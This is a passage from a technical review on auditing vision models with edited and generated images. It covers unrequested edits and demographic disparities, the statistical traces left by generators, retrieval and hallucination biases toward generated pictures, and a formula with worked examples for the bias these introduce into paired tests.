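Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, asked for much smaller changes, such as crimson hair, a handlebar moustache, a Panama hat or a glance to the left. They tested six editors on 1,066 celebrity photographs from the CelebA and CelebSET datasets and produced about a million images. They edited each photograph in sessions of four instructions, applying each edit to the output of the previous one.

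To count spillover, Gemini 2.5 Flash records eight features of the picture before and after each edit: hair colour, hairstyle, hair type, beard, moustache, hat, glasses and head position. If a feature changes that the instruction didn't mention, it counts as an over-edit. The over-editing rate is

over-editing rate = (over-edits in the session) / 4

Five of the six editors averaged 14 to 28 over-edits (unrequested changes) per 100 instructions, depending on the editor and the dataset. The sixth, FLUX.1-Dev, made 64 to 68, but its developers built it mainly for generating images. Several editors straightened the hair or turned it brown when asked for a bob cut, and added a handlebar moustache when asked for mutton chops. The measure covers only eight features, so it didn't count the toothbrush that Qwen-Edit often drew when asked for a "toothbrush moustache".

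On CelebSET, which has labels for skin tone, dark-skinned men had the highest over-editing rate in 23 of 24 comparisons (six editors, four types of session). For hair edits by FLUX.1 Kontext-Pro, their rate was 38.5 per 100 instructions, compared with 20.9 for dark-skinned women, the next-worst group. The exception was hat and glasses edits by Google's Nano Banana, where the rate was 50.3 for dark-skinned women and 32.9 for dark-skinned men. Older faces also fared worse than younger ones in most comparisons. These results rest on few people, since the older group consists of 41 photographs of eight celebrities and the dataset has only 16 dark-skinned men.

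Part of the difference between men and women probably arises because two of the eight listed features are beards and moustaches, and men have more facial hair to lose or alter. That wouldn't explain why darker-skinned men fared worse than lighter-skinned men, but labeling errors might. Gemini's labels matched human annotators' 79.65% of the time, and if it labels the same beard differently before and after an edit, the difference counts as an over-edit. If such inconsistencies are more common for darker faces, their measured over-edit rate would be higher even if the editor treated everyone alike.

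Nair and colleagues found no clear trend by gender or skin tone in how well most editors carried out the requested edits. Gemini gave each output one score for making the change and another for leaving the rest alone, and they used the lower of the two. The lack of a trend suggests that editors fail to make requested changes at fairly similar rates across groups, but the score can't establish this because it also reflects unrequested changes. It also penalises some unrequested changes only lightly. One picture scored 0.8 out of 1 even though the editor had changed the hair colour when asked only for a new hairstyle.

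Faces changed even when the instruction concerned only hair. Nair and colleagues used a face-recognition model to compare each output with other photographs of the same celebrity. Over a session of hair edits with Nano Banana, similarity averaged 23% lower than for the original photograph on CelebA and 17% lower on CelebSET. These figures overstate the loss of likeness because some edits added beards and the researchers had selected originals that closely matched one of the comparison photographs (a similarity above 0.95 on CelebA). A different genuine photograph of the same person might well have scored lower too. Similarity fell with every further edit, and the researchers advise against sequences of more than four edits. For a paired test, it is safer to make each stimulus directly from the original photograph.

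### Why the two sets of results differ

Seo and colleagues found large racial differences, while Nair and colleagues found no clear skin-tone trend in how well editors carry out instructions. The results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. The eight features in the over-editing rate include neither skin tone nor face shape, so an editor could lighten someone's skin by two shades without raising the rate. When the studies measured unrequested changes, both found that darker-skinned people tended to fare worse.

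The instructions also differ. "Make the person's hair crimson red" leaves little unspecified, whereas an instruction to present someone as an executive doesn't specify the clothes, office, lighting or pose. The faces may also matter, because an editor may have been trained on hundreds of pictures of a celebrity and so reproduce that face better than a stranger's. Both studies include FLUX and Qwen models, but the FLUX versions differ, and each of the other editors appears in only one study.

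Experimenters could distinguish between some of these explanations by applying the small hair and hat instructions to the 84 FairFace portraits and scoring skin tone. If the lightening mostly disappeared, the broad instructions would be the likely cause, and experimenters could avoid much of it by requesting smaller edits.

### Edits towards and against stereotypes

Gourabathina and colleagues' benchmark, SEAM-Bench, separately measures whether a model makes the requested change (compliance) and whether it alters anything else (spillover). It contains 316 edits, each defined by two descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as a blue bicycle and a red one in front of the same brick wall. The edits cover 12 types, including colour, material, age, gender and time of day. The benchmark was run on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL, which regenerate the picture from the new description, so the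 results may not carry over to models that edit an image by following an instruction.

Gemma 3, a vision-language model, judges each edit by answering yes-or-no questions about one picture at a time. An edit succeeds if the subject is still there, the old attribute is gone and the new one has appeared. Another 7 to 13 questions cover details that should stay the same, such as whether there is a brick wall behind the bicycle. The preservation error is the average absolute change in Gemma's confidence on these questions between the original and the edited picture. It can miss many changes. For example, a different brick wall would leave the answer unchanged.

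A separate set of 192 edits concerns stereotypes. It covers 96 scenes, each edited once towards the stereotype and once against it. The scenes involve such things as the gender of someone laying bricks, the age of a judge or the colour of a fire extinguisher. The asymmetry is the gap between the success rates in the two directions:

asymmetry = | success rate towards − success rate against |

| Method | SD v1.4: success against | SD v1.4: asymmetry | SDXL: success against | SDXL: asymmetry |
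|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 78.8% | 5.3 points | 76.7% | 4.3 points |
| Best of eight attempts | 85.0% | 7.0 points | 83.3% | 4.3 points |
| TrailMix | 83.8% | 1.8 points | 90.0% | 1.4 points |

The asymmetries are small and rest on few edits. They cover only scenes where both starting pictures matched their descriptions. The published values are consistent with 57 such scenes for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 69 for SDXL. With 57 scenes, an asymmetry of 5.3 points is a difference of three edits, and 1.8 points is a single edit. The measure is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which direction succeeded more often.

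Leaving out the other scenes hides a larger difference, in how often the starting pictures failed. An edit against a stereotype starts from a picture of the stereotype, and for Stable Diffusion v1.4 the success rates of these edits are consistent with 80 usable starting pictures out of 96, so 16 failed. Only 57 scenes had two usable pictures, so at least 23 pictures of the alternative failed. For SDXL, the same calculation gives 6 failures for the stereotype and at least 21 for the alternative. If Gemma judged these pictures correctly, both models failed more often on the counter-stereotypical scene before any editing. A paired test on such attributes would lose more counter-stereotypical pictures than stereotypical ones.

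### What counts as a successful edit

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* reports a success rate of 86.6% for its image edits (4,396 of 5,079), but it counted these successes before checking whether the edits did what they were meant to do. Each edit was supposed to make a different option the correct answer to a multiple-choice question while leaving the rest of the scene alone. Only 2,959 of the 4,396 passed that check, which is 58.3% of the original 5,079. The description of the pipeline gives no criterion for the earlier stage, which may only have established that the editor returned a usable picture.

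The later check tests only indirectly whether the correct answer has changed. A vision-language model scores how faithfully the edited picture follows the instruction, from 0 to 1, but its prompt contains neither the question nor the answers. A pair can score 0.25 either because the edit barely relates to the instruction or because large parts of the scene changed, and the score doesn't show which happened. Rejected pairs went back for a new instruction, so if any of the 2,959 passed on a later attempt, the success rate for a single attempt was below 58.3%.

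## Traces that set generated images apart from photographs

A generator trace is a statistical pattern that the generating process leaves in an image, whatever the image depicts. An edited picture differs statistically from the original photograph because its pixels come from a neural network instead of a camera. If an editor adds flowers to a vase and leaves everything else looking the same, the subject model's response could still change because of the trace and not the flowers. Counting visible changes, such as those to hair, hats or glasses, won't reveal the trace.

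### What the generating process leaves behind

Many diffusion models work on a compressed picture. An encoder shrinks the photograph, the diffusion model alters the compressed version, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why this round trip leaves a trace. They treat a photograph *x* as a scene plus random noise from the camera's sensor. The compressed version *z* has little room for the noise. If the decoder learns to minimise squared error, its best output is roughly the average of all the photographs that share the same *z*:

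*x̃* ≈ E[*x* | *z*]

The noise largely cancels out in this average. The variance of the photographs splits into two parts,

Var(*x*) = Var(E[*x* | *z*]) + E[Var(*x* | *z*)]

and the decoder reproduces only the first. The missing part is mostly fine grain, so the output is slightly too smooth. Developers also train these networks on other objectives, which makes the derivation approximate.

Experiments support this. Nebioglu and colleagues studied inpainting, where a model regenerates only a masked region, and measured how the frequency content of the unmasked background changed. Encoding and decoding the image with the autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of the change, and the denoising steps contributed another 1.6%. One detector of generated images flagged 91% of real photographs as fake after they had only been passed through the autoencoder. When the researchers pasted the original pixels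 back around the inpainted region, the same detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 55%, close to chance. The inpainting models were fairly old, such as Stable Diffusion v1.4, but the researchers report the same smoothing in the autoencoders of SDXL and FLUX.1.

Upsampling can leave a second kind of trace, a faint, regularly spaced pattern. Decoders and GANs build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, filling in the new positions with learned filters. The pattern arises because the same filters run across the whole picture.

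Generators also differ in the image statistics they learn. In *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints*, Song and AbdAlmageed (2022) compared 23 generators of four types, including GANs and diffusion models. All were trained on the same celebrity photographs, prepared in the same way, yet each left a distinguishable trace in its images. Closely related models, such as StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, left similar traces. Two images of the same thing therefore carry different traces if they come from different generators.

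### What people miss and encoders register

People can see some of these traces. In a test by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 participants told photographs from inpainted pictures with 63.8% accuracy, which fell to 56.2% once the original background was restored. A slightly smooth grain is hard to notice because it doesn't alter any object in the scene. But a vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, can combine the same faint regularity from thousands of places in the picture.

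Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, measured how strongly several encoders separate generated images from real ones. They subtracted each encoder's text vector for "a real image" from its vector for "an AI-generated image", then scored images by how far their vectors pointed in that direction. Across 24 image collections, generated images scored 0.3 standard deviations above real ones with CLIP ViT-L/14, an older encoder. With the newer PE-Core and MoE-ViE, the gaps were 2.1 and 2.4 standard deviations. The newer encoders may have seen more generated images, labelled as such, during training.

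The 0.3 means only that this pair of phrases doesn't separate generated images from photographs. CLIP's vectors do contain the difference, since simple classifiers fitted to them can detect generated images. A gap of 2.4 doesn't show that a subject model built on the encoder will answer questions about vases differently, because the vector can contain information that the model's output doesn't depend on.

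Part of the gap may come from other differences between the collections. In many datasets, real images are mostly JPEGs and generated ones mostly PNGs, and saving the same photographs at other sizes and in other formats shifted their scores by about 0.9 standard deviations. But when Xu, Zhou and colleagues corrected for format and image type and tried all 16 combinations of four kinds of file processing for the real and generated images, their detector still averaged an AUROC of 97.2, so format can't explain most of the separation. For a paired test, the experimenter can remove this difference by saving the stimulus and the control image at the same size and in the same format.

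### Retrieval models that ranked generated images first

The best-known evidence that a subject model's output can depend on an image's origin comes from text-image retrieval, in which a model ranks pictures by how well they match a caption. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) added a generated counterpart for every photograph in two test sets, Flickr30k and MSCOCO, and checked whether the photograph or its counterpart ranked higher.

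Each photograph came with five captions. A language model merged them into one description, Stable Diffusion XL generated several pictures from it, and the researchers kept the one whose CLIP vector was closest to the photograph's. Five people then compared the photograph and the generated picture with the captions. For Flickr30k, they found the photograph more relevant in 46% of cases, the generated picture in 14%, and neither in 40%. The figures for MSCOCO were almost the same.

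The table shows how often the correct photograph or its generated counterpart came first. For the remaining captions, some other picture did.

| Retrieval model | Flickr30k: photograph first | Flickr30k: generated first | MSCOCO: photograph first | MSCOCO: generated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | 20.5% | 44.1% |
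| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| BEiT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |

The preference is very large for FLAVA, modest for most of the other models, and absent at the top rank for BEiT-3. An image's origin can therefore matter a lot, but the size of the effect in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

Another possible explanation is that the generated pictures match the queries more closely. Stable Diffusion drew them from the captions later used as queries, so they may show what the captions mention and fewer other things. Photographs usually include clutter, which may lower their match scores even if people consider them more relevant. The researchers also found that retrieval from only generated pictures was generally no better than from only photographs. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because raising every generated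 picture's score by the same amount would leave their order unchanged.

To find the cause, Xu, Deng and colleagues trained a version of VSE with a penalty whenever a generated picture scored above its photograph. They measured the remaining preference as

relative difference = 2(*M*ₚ − *M*ₘ) / (*M*ₚ + *M*ₘ) × 100%

where *M*ₚ and *M*ₘ are ranking scores for photographs and generated (machine-made) pictures. A negative value means that generated pictures rank higher. Applying the penalty to half of the offending pairs changed the value for first place on Flickr30k from −10.4% to −1.4%. Applying it to all of them overshot to +129%.

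They then encoded each generated picture with both the original and the retrained model and subtracted one vector from the other. The differences were similar even for pictures of quite different subjects. When they reversed this difference and added it to the photographs' vectors in the original model, the figure changed from −10.4% to +17.9%, meaning photographs ranked higher. They conclude that generated pictures cause the encoder to add some shared information that raises the match score.

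Training had shaped the difference to lower match scores, so reversing it should raise them, which limits what this result can establish. The experiment does show that one roughly common shift is enough to produce the preference, but not whether that shift comes from a smooth grain, a tidy composition or something else the generated pictures share.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat on still images with retrieval models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer result is in *Generative Ghost* (2025), which reports that several video retrieval models ranked generated videos above real ones, whichever generator had produced them. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines when the equivalent preference for machine-written text emerges in training. Training may matter for images too, since VSE's preference for generated pictures grew when Xu, Deng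 and colleagues replaced more of its training photographs with them. Newer models have probably seen more generated pictures, so they are worth testing, but the result can't be assumed.

### More errors when describing generated images

In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether vision-language models hallucinate more, for instance by mentioning absent objects, when the picture is generated. They matched generated images to photographs more strictly. GPT-4V described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human annotations and shortened it. Stable Diffusion v1.5 then generated many candidate images from the result. The researchers discarded any in which a segmentation program found extra or missing objects, and chose among the rest by similarity to the photograph and the annotations.

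One of their two tests, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains an object. All five models they tested were less accurate on generated pictures, by 0.6 to 8.1 points depending on the model and the type of question. But the errors of the two most accurate models aren't mainly hallucinations. Half the questions are about objects that are present, so a model's error rates for present and absent objects can be calculated from its published accuracy and share of "yes" answers. The table gives the results for randomly chosen objects.

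| Model | Picture | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Photograph | 91.2% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Generated | 79.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-VL | Photograph | 74.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-VL | Generated | 59.5% | 2.7% |

Both models missed many more objects in the generated pictures but reported hardly any more that weren't there. The trace may have made objects harder to recognise. Alternatively, Stable Diffusion v1.5 may have drawn some objects badly or left them out, and the segmentation program failed to detect this. In that case the model's "no" was reasonable, and the fault lies in the stimulus, which lacks the intended change.

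The other test, AMBER, gives better evidence of hallucination because the models describe each picture freely. The rate of invented objects rose from 7.2% to 12.1% for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 6.8% to 10.0% for Qwen-VL, but only from 22.1% to 22.2% for mPLUG-Owl. Here too, an object that the generator added by mistake would count against the model. On AMBER's questions about whether an object was present, Qwen-VL was more accurate with generated pictures (87.4% against 82.5%), but every object in those questions was absent, and Qwen-VL readily answers "no".

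Gao and colleagues also found that invented objects appeared mostly near the beginning of descriptions of photographs but were spread more evenly through descriptions of generated pictures. Asking for a detailed description instead of a brief one widened the gap in invented objects between the two kinds of image for three of four models and narrowed it for mPLUG-Owl.

They suspect the projection module, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. A version of MiniGPT-4 without one such module, the Q-former, placed generated pictures closer to their photographs and showed a smaller gap in errors. For LLaVA, the gap was 4.35 points with a multi-layer projection and 6.41 with a single layer. However, the compared versions also used different language models, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, so the projection may not be responsible.

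No one seems to have repeated this study on vision-language models from 2025 or 2026 either. It tested models from 2023 and used Stable Diffusion v1.5, which draws small objects much less reliably than current generators. The gaps it reported are therefore poor estimates of what a test run today would find.

### Generated pictures of stripes, leather and cast iron

More recent evidence comes from a study of how classifiers process generated images. Researchers sometimes represent a concept such as "striped" as a direction in a classifier's internal activations. They compute it by subtracting the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures that show it. They then use this concept vector to estimate how much stripes contribute to, say, the classification "zebra". Generating the pictures would save the work of collecting them.

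*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested generated images as substitutes for real ones across 41 concepts, using three generators (FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) and four image classifiers. The study compared 200 images per concept from each generator with 50 to 120 real ones.

The vectors from real and generated pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Similarity varied widely between concepts, with 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" and 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron".

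Generated pictures were also less varied. Vectors from two separate samples of generated pictures agreed more closely than vectors from two equally large samples of real ones. The average similarity of CLIP vectors was also higher among generated pictures (0.86 to 0.91) than among real ones (0.74). Between real and generated pictures, it was 0.67 to 0.71. If these averages are comparable, a generated picture of a concept is nearly as close to a real one, as measured by CLIP, as two real ones are to each other, and the lack of variety is a larger problem than the distance from real pictures. The prompts may explain some of the lack of variety, since they used one fixed template for all textures and another for all objects.

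The choice of pictures also affected the estimated importance of a concept. Scores based on real and generated pictures differed by about 0.04 on average, more than the effect of removing the concept. When GPT-Image-1 edited the concept out of photographs, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball, the score fell by 0.031 with the vector from real pictures and by 0.013 to 0.016 with the vectors from generated ones. An experimenter relying on generated pictures would have concluded that the concept mattered about half as much.

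These differences reflect both what the pictures show and how they were made. Astolfi and colleagues used the same set of concept-free pictures for both vectors. If those were photographs, the vector from generated images separates striped from unstriped pictures and also generated pictures from photographs. The study therefore can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the trace of generation and how much from content, such as unusual-looking cast iron.

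### Which comparisons are exposed

A simple model of the subject model's average output shows when the trace enters the measured effect. Let *T* be 1 if the picture has the target attribute and 0 if not, and let *G* be 1 for a generated picture and 0 for a photograph:

output = *b* + *rT* + *gG* + *hTG*

Here *b* is the output for a photograph without the attribute, *r* is the effect of the attribute in photographs, and *g* is the effect of the trace when the attribute is absent. The last term, *h*, is how much the trace changes the effect of the attribute.

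The vase detector's scores averaged 0.89 for generated pictures with flowers and 0.51 for those without. Suppose the experimenter also had matching photographs, again with fictional scores:

| | No flowers | Flowers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Pictures from one generator | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Comparing a photograph of an empty vase with its edited version gives a difference of 0.89 − 0.47 = 0.42, which is *r* + *g* + *h*. Both *g* and *h* are included because the two pictures differ in origin as well as in the flowers. If both pictures come from the same generator, the difference is 0.38, or *r* + *h*. The constant shift *g* of 0.04 cancels, but the 0.08 from *h* remains. A sham edit, which sends the photograph through the editor without changing the flowers, also aims to cancel *g* but likewise leaves *h*.

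*h* can arise in ordinary ways. The generator may draw flowers that are unusually clear and typical, so the detector responds to them more strongly than to real ones. Or the trace may shift an internal score that the model then converts to a value between 0 and 1. With the usual S-shaped (logistic) function, raising the internal score from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, a difference of 0.38. If a trace adds 1 to the internal scores for both pictures, the output rises only from 0.73 to 0.95, a difference of 0.22, so the measured effect changes even though both scores shifted equally.

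Xu, Zhou and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in their detector. Compression changed the scores of generated images less than those of real ones, so a correction based on real images alone couldn't remove its whole effect. In a paired test, separating *h* from *r* requires photographs with and without the attribute.

In some designs, the stimulus and control share less of the trace than they seem to. Images from two different generators have different traces, as do two images from the same editor if one has passed through it more times. Pasting the original pixels back around edited flowers removes the trace from the background but leaves it in the flowers. The trace then appears exactly where the target attribute does, so a subject model that responds to smooth patches could seem to respond to flowers.

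## How unintended changes distort the measured effect

Suppose an experimenter uses an image-editing model to turn photographs of women into photographs of men, and measures how the subject model's score for "doctor" changes. The editing model may leave some of the women unchanged, it may add a tie, and it leaves artifacts in every picture. All three can shift the measured effect. If the subject model responds to attributes in a simple way, a short formula gives the size of each shift.

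### A formula for the bias

Start from the earlier equation for generator traces, leave out its interaction term for now, and add a term for each non-target attribute that the subject model responds to:

output = *b* + *rT* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ + *gG*

As before, *T* marks the target attribute and *r* is its effect, *G* marks a generated picture and *g* is its effect, and *b* is the baseline. *A*ₖ is the amount of non-target attribute *k* in the picture, such as 1 for a tie and 0 for no tie. The subject model's sensitivity to that attribute, *w*ₖ, is how much the output changes when *A*ₖ rises by 1.

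Subtracting the control image's output from the stimulus's removes the baseline and every attribute that is the same in both. Averaging over all pairs then gives

measured effect = *qr* + Σₖ *d*ₖ*w*ₖ + *gD*

Here *q* is the compliance rate, the share of pairs in which the target attribute really changes. *d*ₖ is the average change in attribute *k* from control to stimulus. It has a sign, so it is zero if the editor adds ties to some pictures and removes them from equally many others. *D* is 1 if only the stimulus has passed through the generator and 0 if both images have. Subtracting *r* leaves the bias:

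bias = −(1 − *q*)*r* + Σₖ *d*ₖ*w*ₖ + *gD*

The middle term is a sum of products, so an extra change matters only if it tends to go in one direction and the subject model responds to it.

The formula assumes that effects are additive, so a tie raises the score by the same amount no matter who wears it. It also assumes that the list of attributes includes everything that affects the subject model's output, which an experimenter can never fully verify.

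### Worked examples with a doctor score

Suppose the doctor score doesn't depend on gender (*r* = 0), but a tie raises it by 0.25. The editor turns every woman into a man as requested, but also adds a tie to 40% of the images. The measured effect is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model favours men's faces.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias, because the same editor would add ties to the new images too. With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the score differences, the standard error is 0.2/√1,000 = 0.0063, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.088 to 0.112. With 10,000 pairs, the interval narrows to between 0.096 and 0.104, but it is still centered on the wrong value. It only describes how much the average would vary if the experimenter repeated the test with new photographs and the same editor.

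Failed edits, by contrast, make a real effect look smaller. If being a man raises the score by 0.10 but 20% of the edits fail, the measured effect is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, assuming nothing else changes. With 1,000 pairs, the interval is 0.068 to 0.092, which excludes the true value. Dividing by the compliance rate (the share of edits that succeed) gives the true value, 0.08/0.80 = 0.10, but only if the editor changed nothing else. If 20% of the edits had failed in the first example and 40% of the images had still gained a tie, dividing would have raised the false effect from 0.10 to 0.125.

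An unrequested change can also cancel a real effect. Suppose being a man raises the score by 0.10, as before, and every edit succeeds, but the editor also replaces a white coat with a suit in 25% of the images. If losing the coat lowers the score by 0.40, the measured effect is 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0. The interval, from −0.012 to 0.012, looks like strong evidence that gender has no effect.

Some designs also add the trace term. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) uses a GAN to add a smile to neutral photographs of Donald Trump and leaves the neutral versions unedited. Only the smiling pictures carry a trace, so *D* is 1.

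### The same bias in survey experiments

Social scientists face this problem when they use text. To learn how negative campaigning affects voters, researchers have to show them whole advertisements, which also differ in other ways. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a feature a latent treatment if researchers can change it only by changing the text that contains it. A target attribute in a picture is a latent treatment in the same sense.

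They give a made-up example in which a negative advertisement lowers turnout by 5 percentage points if it doesn't discuss policy and by 11 if it does. Half of all advertisements discuss policy, so the average effect is a fall of 8 points. But only 25% of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with 67% of the others, and turnout is higher among voters who see policy advertisements. Comparing voters who saw negative advertisements with voters who saw the others therefore gives a fall of 10.7 points. Showing advertisements to voters at random doesn't remove this error, because the imbalance is in the advertisements. Similarly, choosing photographs at random for editing doesn't balance the changes the editor makes to them.

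The problem is common: Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments that used text, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, and in 66% of them another feature of the text could have accounted for the effect. The bias shrinks as the other feature becomes rarer or less related to the outcome, much as the product *d*ₖ*w*ₖ shrinks when either factor does.

*The Confounder Trap* (2026) also defines the effect of a latent treatment as the effect of changing it while the text's other features stay the same. The paper assumes that a researcher's label for a text matches what the reader perceives, which is reasonable if the treatment is the presence of specific words. An experimenter who labels each stimulus by the instruction given to the editor makes the same assumption and in effect sets *q* to 1.

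In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) studied over 9,000 protest photographs that people had rated for violence. Night scenes received higher ratings, but they also more often showed fire, smoke, confrontations and police. After adjusting for other features of the images, Imai and Nakamura estimated the effect of night at less than half of the raw difference. The true effect is unknown, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the bias. An image editor that adds fire when asked for a night scene would introduce the same kind of bias into tests that use generated images.

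### Information equivalence

The closest parallel to spillover comes from experiments about beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined studies that describe an imaginary country as a democracy or not and ask whether people would support attacking it. The description may also change what people believe about the country's wealth, religion or location. Information equivalence is the requirement that it should not:

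*B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0) for every respondent *i*

*Z* is the version of the text the respondent reads, and *B*ᵢ is that person's beliefs about background features, which should be the same for either version. If these beliefs change with the version, the difference between the two groups' answers may not reflect the effect of believing that the country is a democracy.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the requirement on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. As placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, they asked about ten background features, such as whether the country was rich, mostly Christian or a US ally. With the basic description, people told that the country was a democracy differed from those told it was not in their beliefs about all ten features, and the differences were in the direction of the real-world correlations.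 Spillover from image generators can follow the same pattern, so the correlations in ordinary photographs suggest which extra changes to expect.

Specifying more details only partly helped. When the text stated the country's trade and alliances, beliefs about those differed less, but beliefs about its region, wealth, religion, race and oil reserves still differed considerably. Adding details can also make the problem worse. If the text places the country in the Middle East, a reader can infer more about its religion from the word "democracy" than if the country could be anywhere in the world. Similarly, a prompt that specifies the clothes in a picture may still let the hair and background change.

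The most effective remedy was a story in which chance determined whether the country remained a democracy, depending on whether its president survived a shooting. People who read this version inferred much less about the country's other features. A portrait has no obvious equivalent, because the subject model is given only the face, without an explanation of how the person came to look that way.

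The requirement also has to change when the subject is a vision model. In a paired test, information equivalence has to hold for what the images show, but requiring it of the model's inferences too would exclude part of the effect under study. In a survey, the two versions of the text can be identical apart from one word, and the extra beliefs arise in the reader. Fong and Grimmer point out that differences in the text itself are a separate problem that comes first. With images, if the edited portrait contains a tie that its control lacks, that difference in a non-target attribute is drift. If there is no tie but the model gives a higher score because it has learned to associate men's faces with doctors, the increase is attribute reliance, which the experimenter wants to measure.

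### Drift that differs between groups

Many audits test whether a subject model treats groups of people differently. If the same drift occurs in both groups and the model responds to it the same way, the bias cancels when the experimenter subtracts one group's measured effect from the other's. Drift that is more common in one group adds a difference to the result that doesn't come from how the model treats the groups.

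*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) describes how this can happen when someone edits a moustache onto a woman's face. The generators it examines had learned to avoid unrealistic pictures, and women with moustaches are very rare in photographs of celebrities. Such a generator may leave out the moustache, or remove features associated with women so that the moustache fits. The numbers below are fictional.

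| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of a moustache on the doctor score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Edits that add the moustache | 100% | 60% |
| Edits that also shorten the hair | 0% | 40% |
| Effect of shorter hair on the score | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Measured effect | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 pairs per group and the same standard deviation as before, the interval for the gap of 0.06 runs from about 0.04 to 0.08. An auditor would report that the model responds less to moustaches on women, although it responds equally to moustaches on men and women. One of the 2019 generators, AttGAN, did add the moustache, but its pictures got worse as it edited more attributes. Newer editors probably fail at this edit less often, but the audits of portrait editing found that they still make more unrequested changes to some groups' portraits than to others'.

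### When one attribute changes the effect of another

The additive formula breaks down if the effect of the target attribute depends on something else in the picture. Suppose the doctor score rewards ties mostly on men:

| | No tie | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Man | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The editor again turns women without ties into men and adds a tie in 40% of the images. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, so the measured effect is 0.10, as in the first example. This time, how much of the effect is attributed to gender and how much to ties depends on which change is calculated first. If gender is changed first, it adds nothing, and the ties account for the full 0.10. If the ties are added first, they add 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the change of gender adds the other 0.08.

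Even a perfect editor wouldn't settle the matter. With portraits that never contain a tie, the effect of gender would be 0, and with portraits that always contain one it would be 0.20. Fong and Grimmer call the result of such a test local, because it holds only for the features that the experimenter kept constant. Their solution is to define the effect as an average over the other features:

average effect = Σ_*b* [*E*(*Y* | *T* = 1, *b*) − *E*(*Y* | *T* = 0, *b*)] · Pr(*b*)

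Here *Y* is the output, *b* now stands for one combination of the other features, and Pr(*b*) is how common that combination is. If 30% of the relevant portraits contain a tie, the average effect of gender is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Estimating this average requires many different scenes, each with and without the target attribute. In Fong and Grimmer's review, 97% of the survey experiments used only one text per condition.

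A milder problem arises when the editor makes unintended changes more often in pictures whose scores are more sensitive to them. Suppose half the pictures are close-ups, and a tie raises the score by 0.40 in close-ups and 0.10 in other pictures. The editor adds ties to 70% of the close-ups and 10% of the rest. Multiplying the average rate of 40% by the average sensitivity of 0.25 gives 0.10, but the ties raise the average score by 0.145.

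### What filtering leaves behind

Experimenters often discard pairs in which the edit failed or changed too much. This can remove much of the drift, but the remaining pairs may not represent the original photographs. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs are plain portraits, in which the target attribute raises the score by 0.05, and half are crowded scenes, in which it raises the score by 0.15. The average effect is 0.10. If 90% of the portraits and 30% of the crowded scenes pass the filter, 450 portraits and 150 scenes remain. Their average effect is

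(450 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.15)/600 = 0.075

Even if every remaining pair were perfect, the result would still be a quarter too low for the original set. Dividing by the compliance rate has the same limitation. Dafoe and colleagues call the result the complier average causal effect because it covers only those whom the manipulation changed, which here means the photographs the editor could handle. Stereotypes can also affect which images are lost, as they did with Stable Diffusion's starting pictures in Gourabathina and colleagues' benchmark.

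Filtering can also create correlations between attributes. Parafita and Vitrià demonstrated this deliberately with computer-drawn rooms. They gave each floor and each wall a colour value between 0 and 1, set the picture's brightness to roughly the average of the two, and rejected pictures with a brightness outside 0.4 to 0.6. A picture with a floor value of 0.2 passes only if the wall's value is roughly 0.6 to 1, and one with a floor value of 0.8 passes only if the wall's is roughly 0 to 0.4. The two colours had been unrelated, but among the remaining pictures a high value for one goes with a low value for the other. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it arises because the filter selects on something that both attributes influence, in this case brightness.

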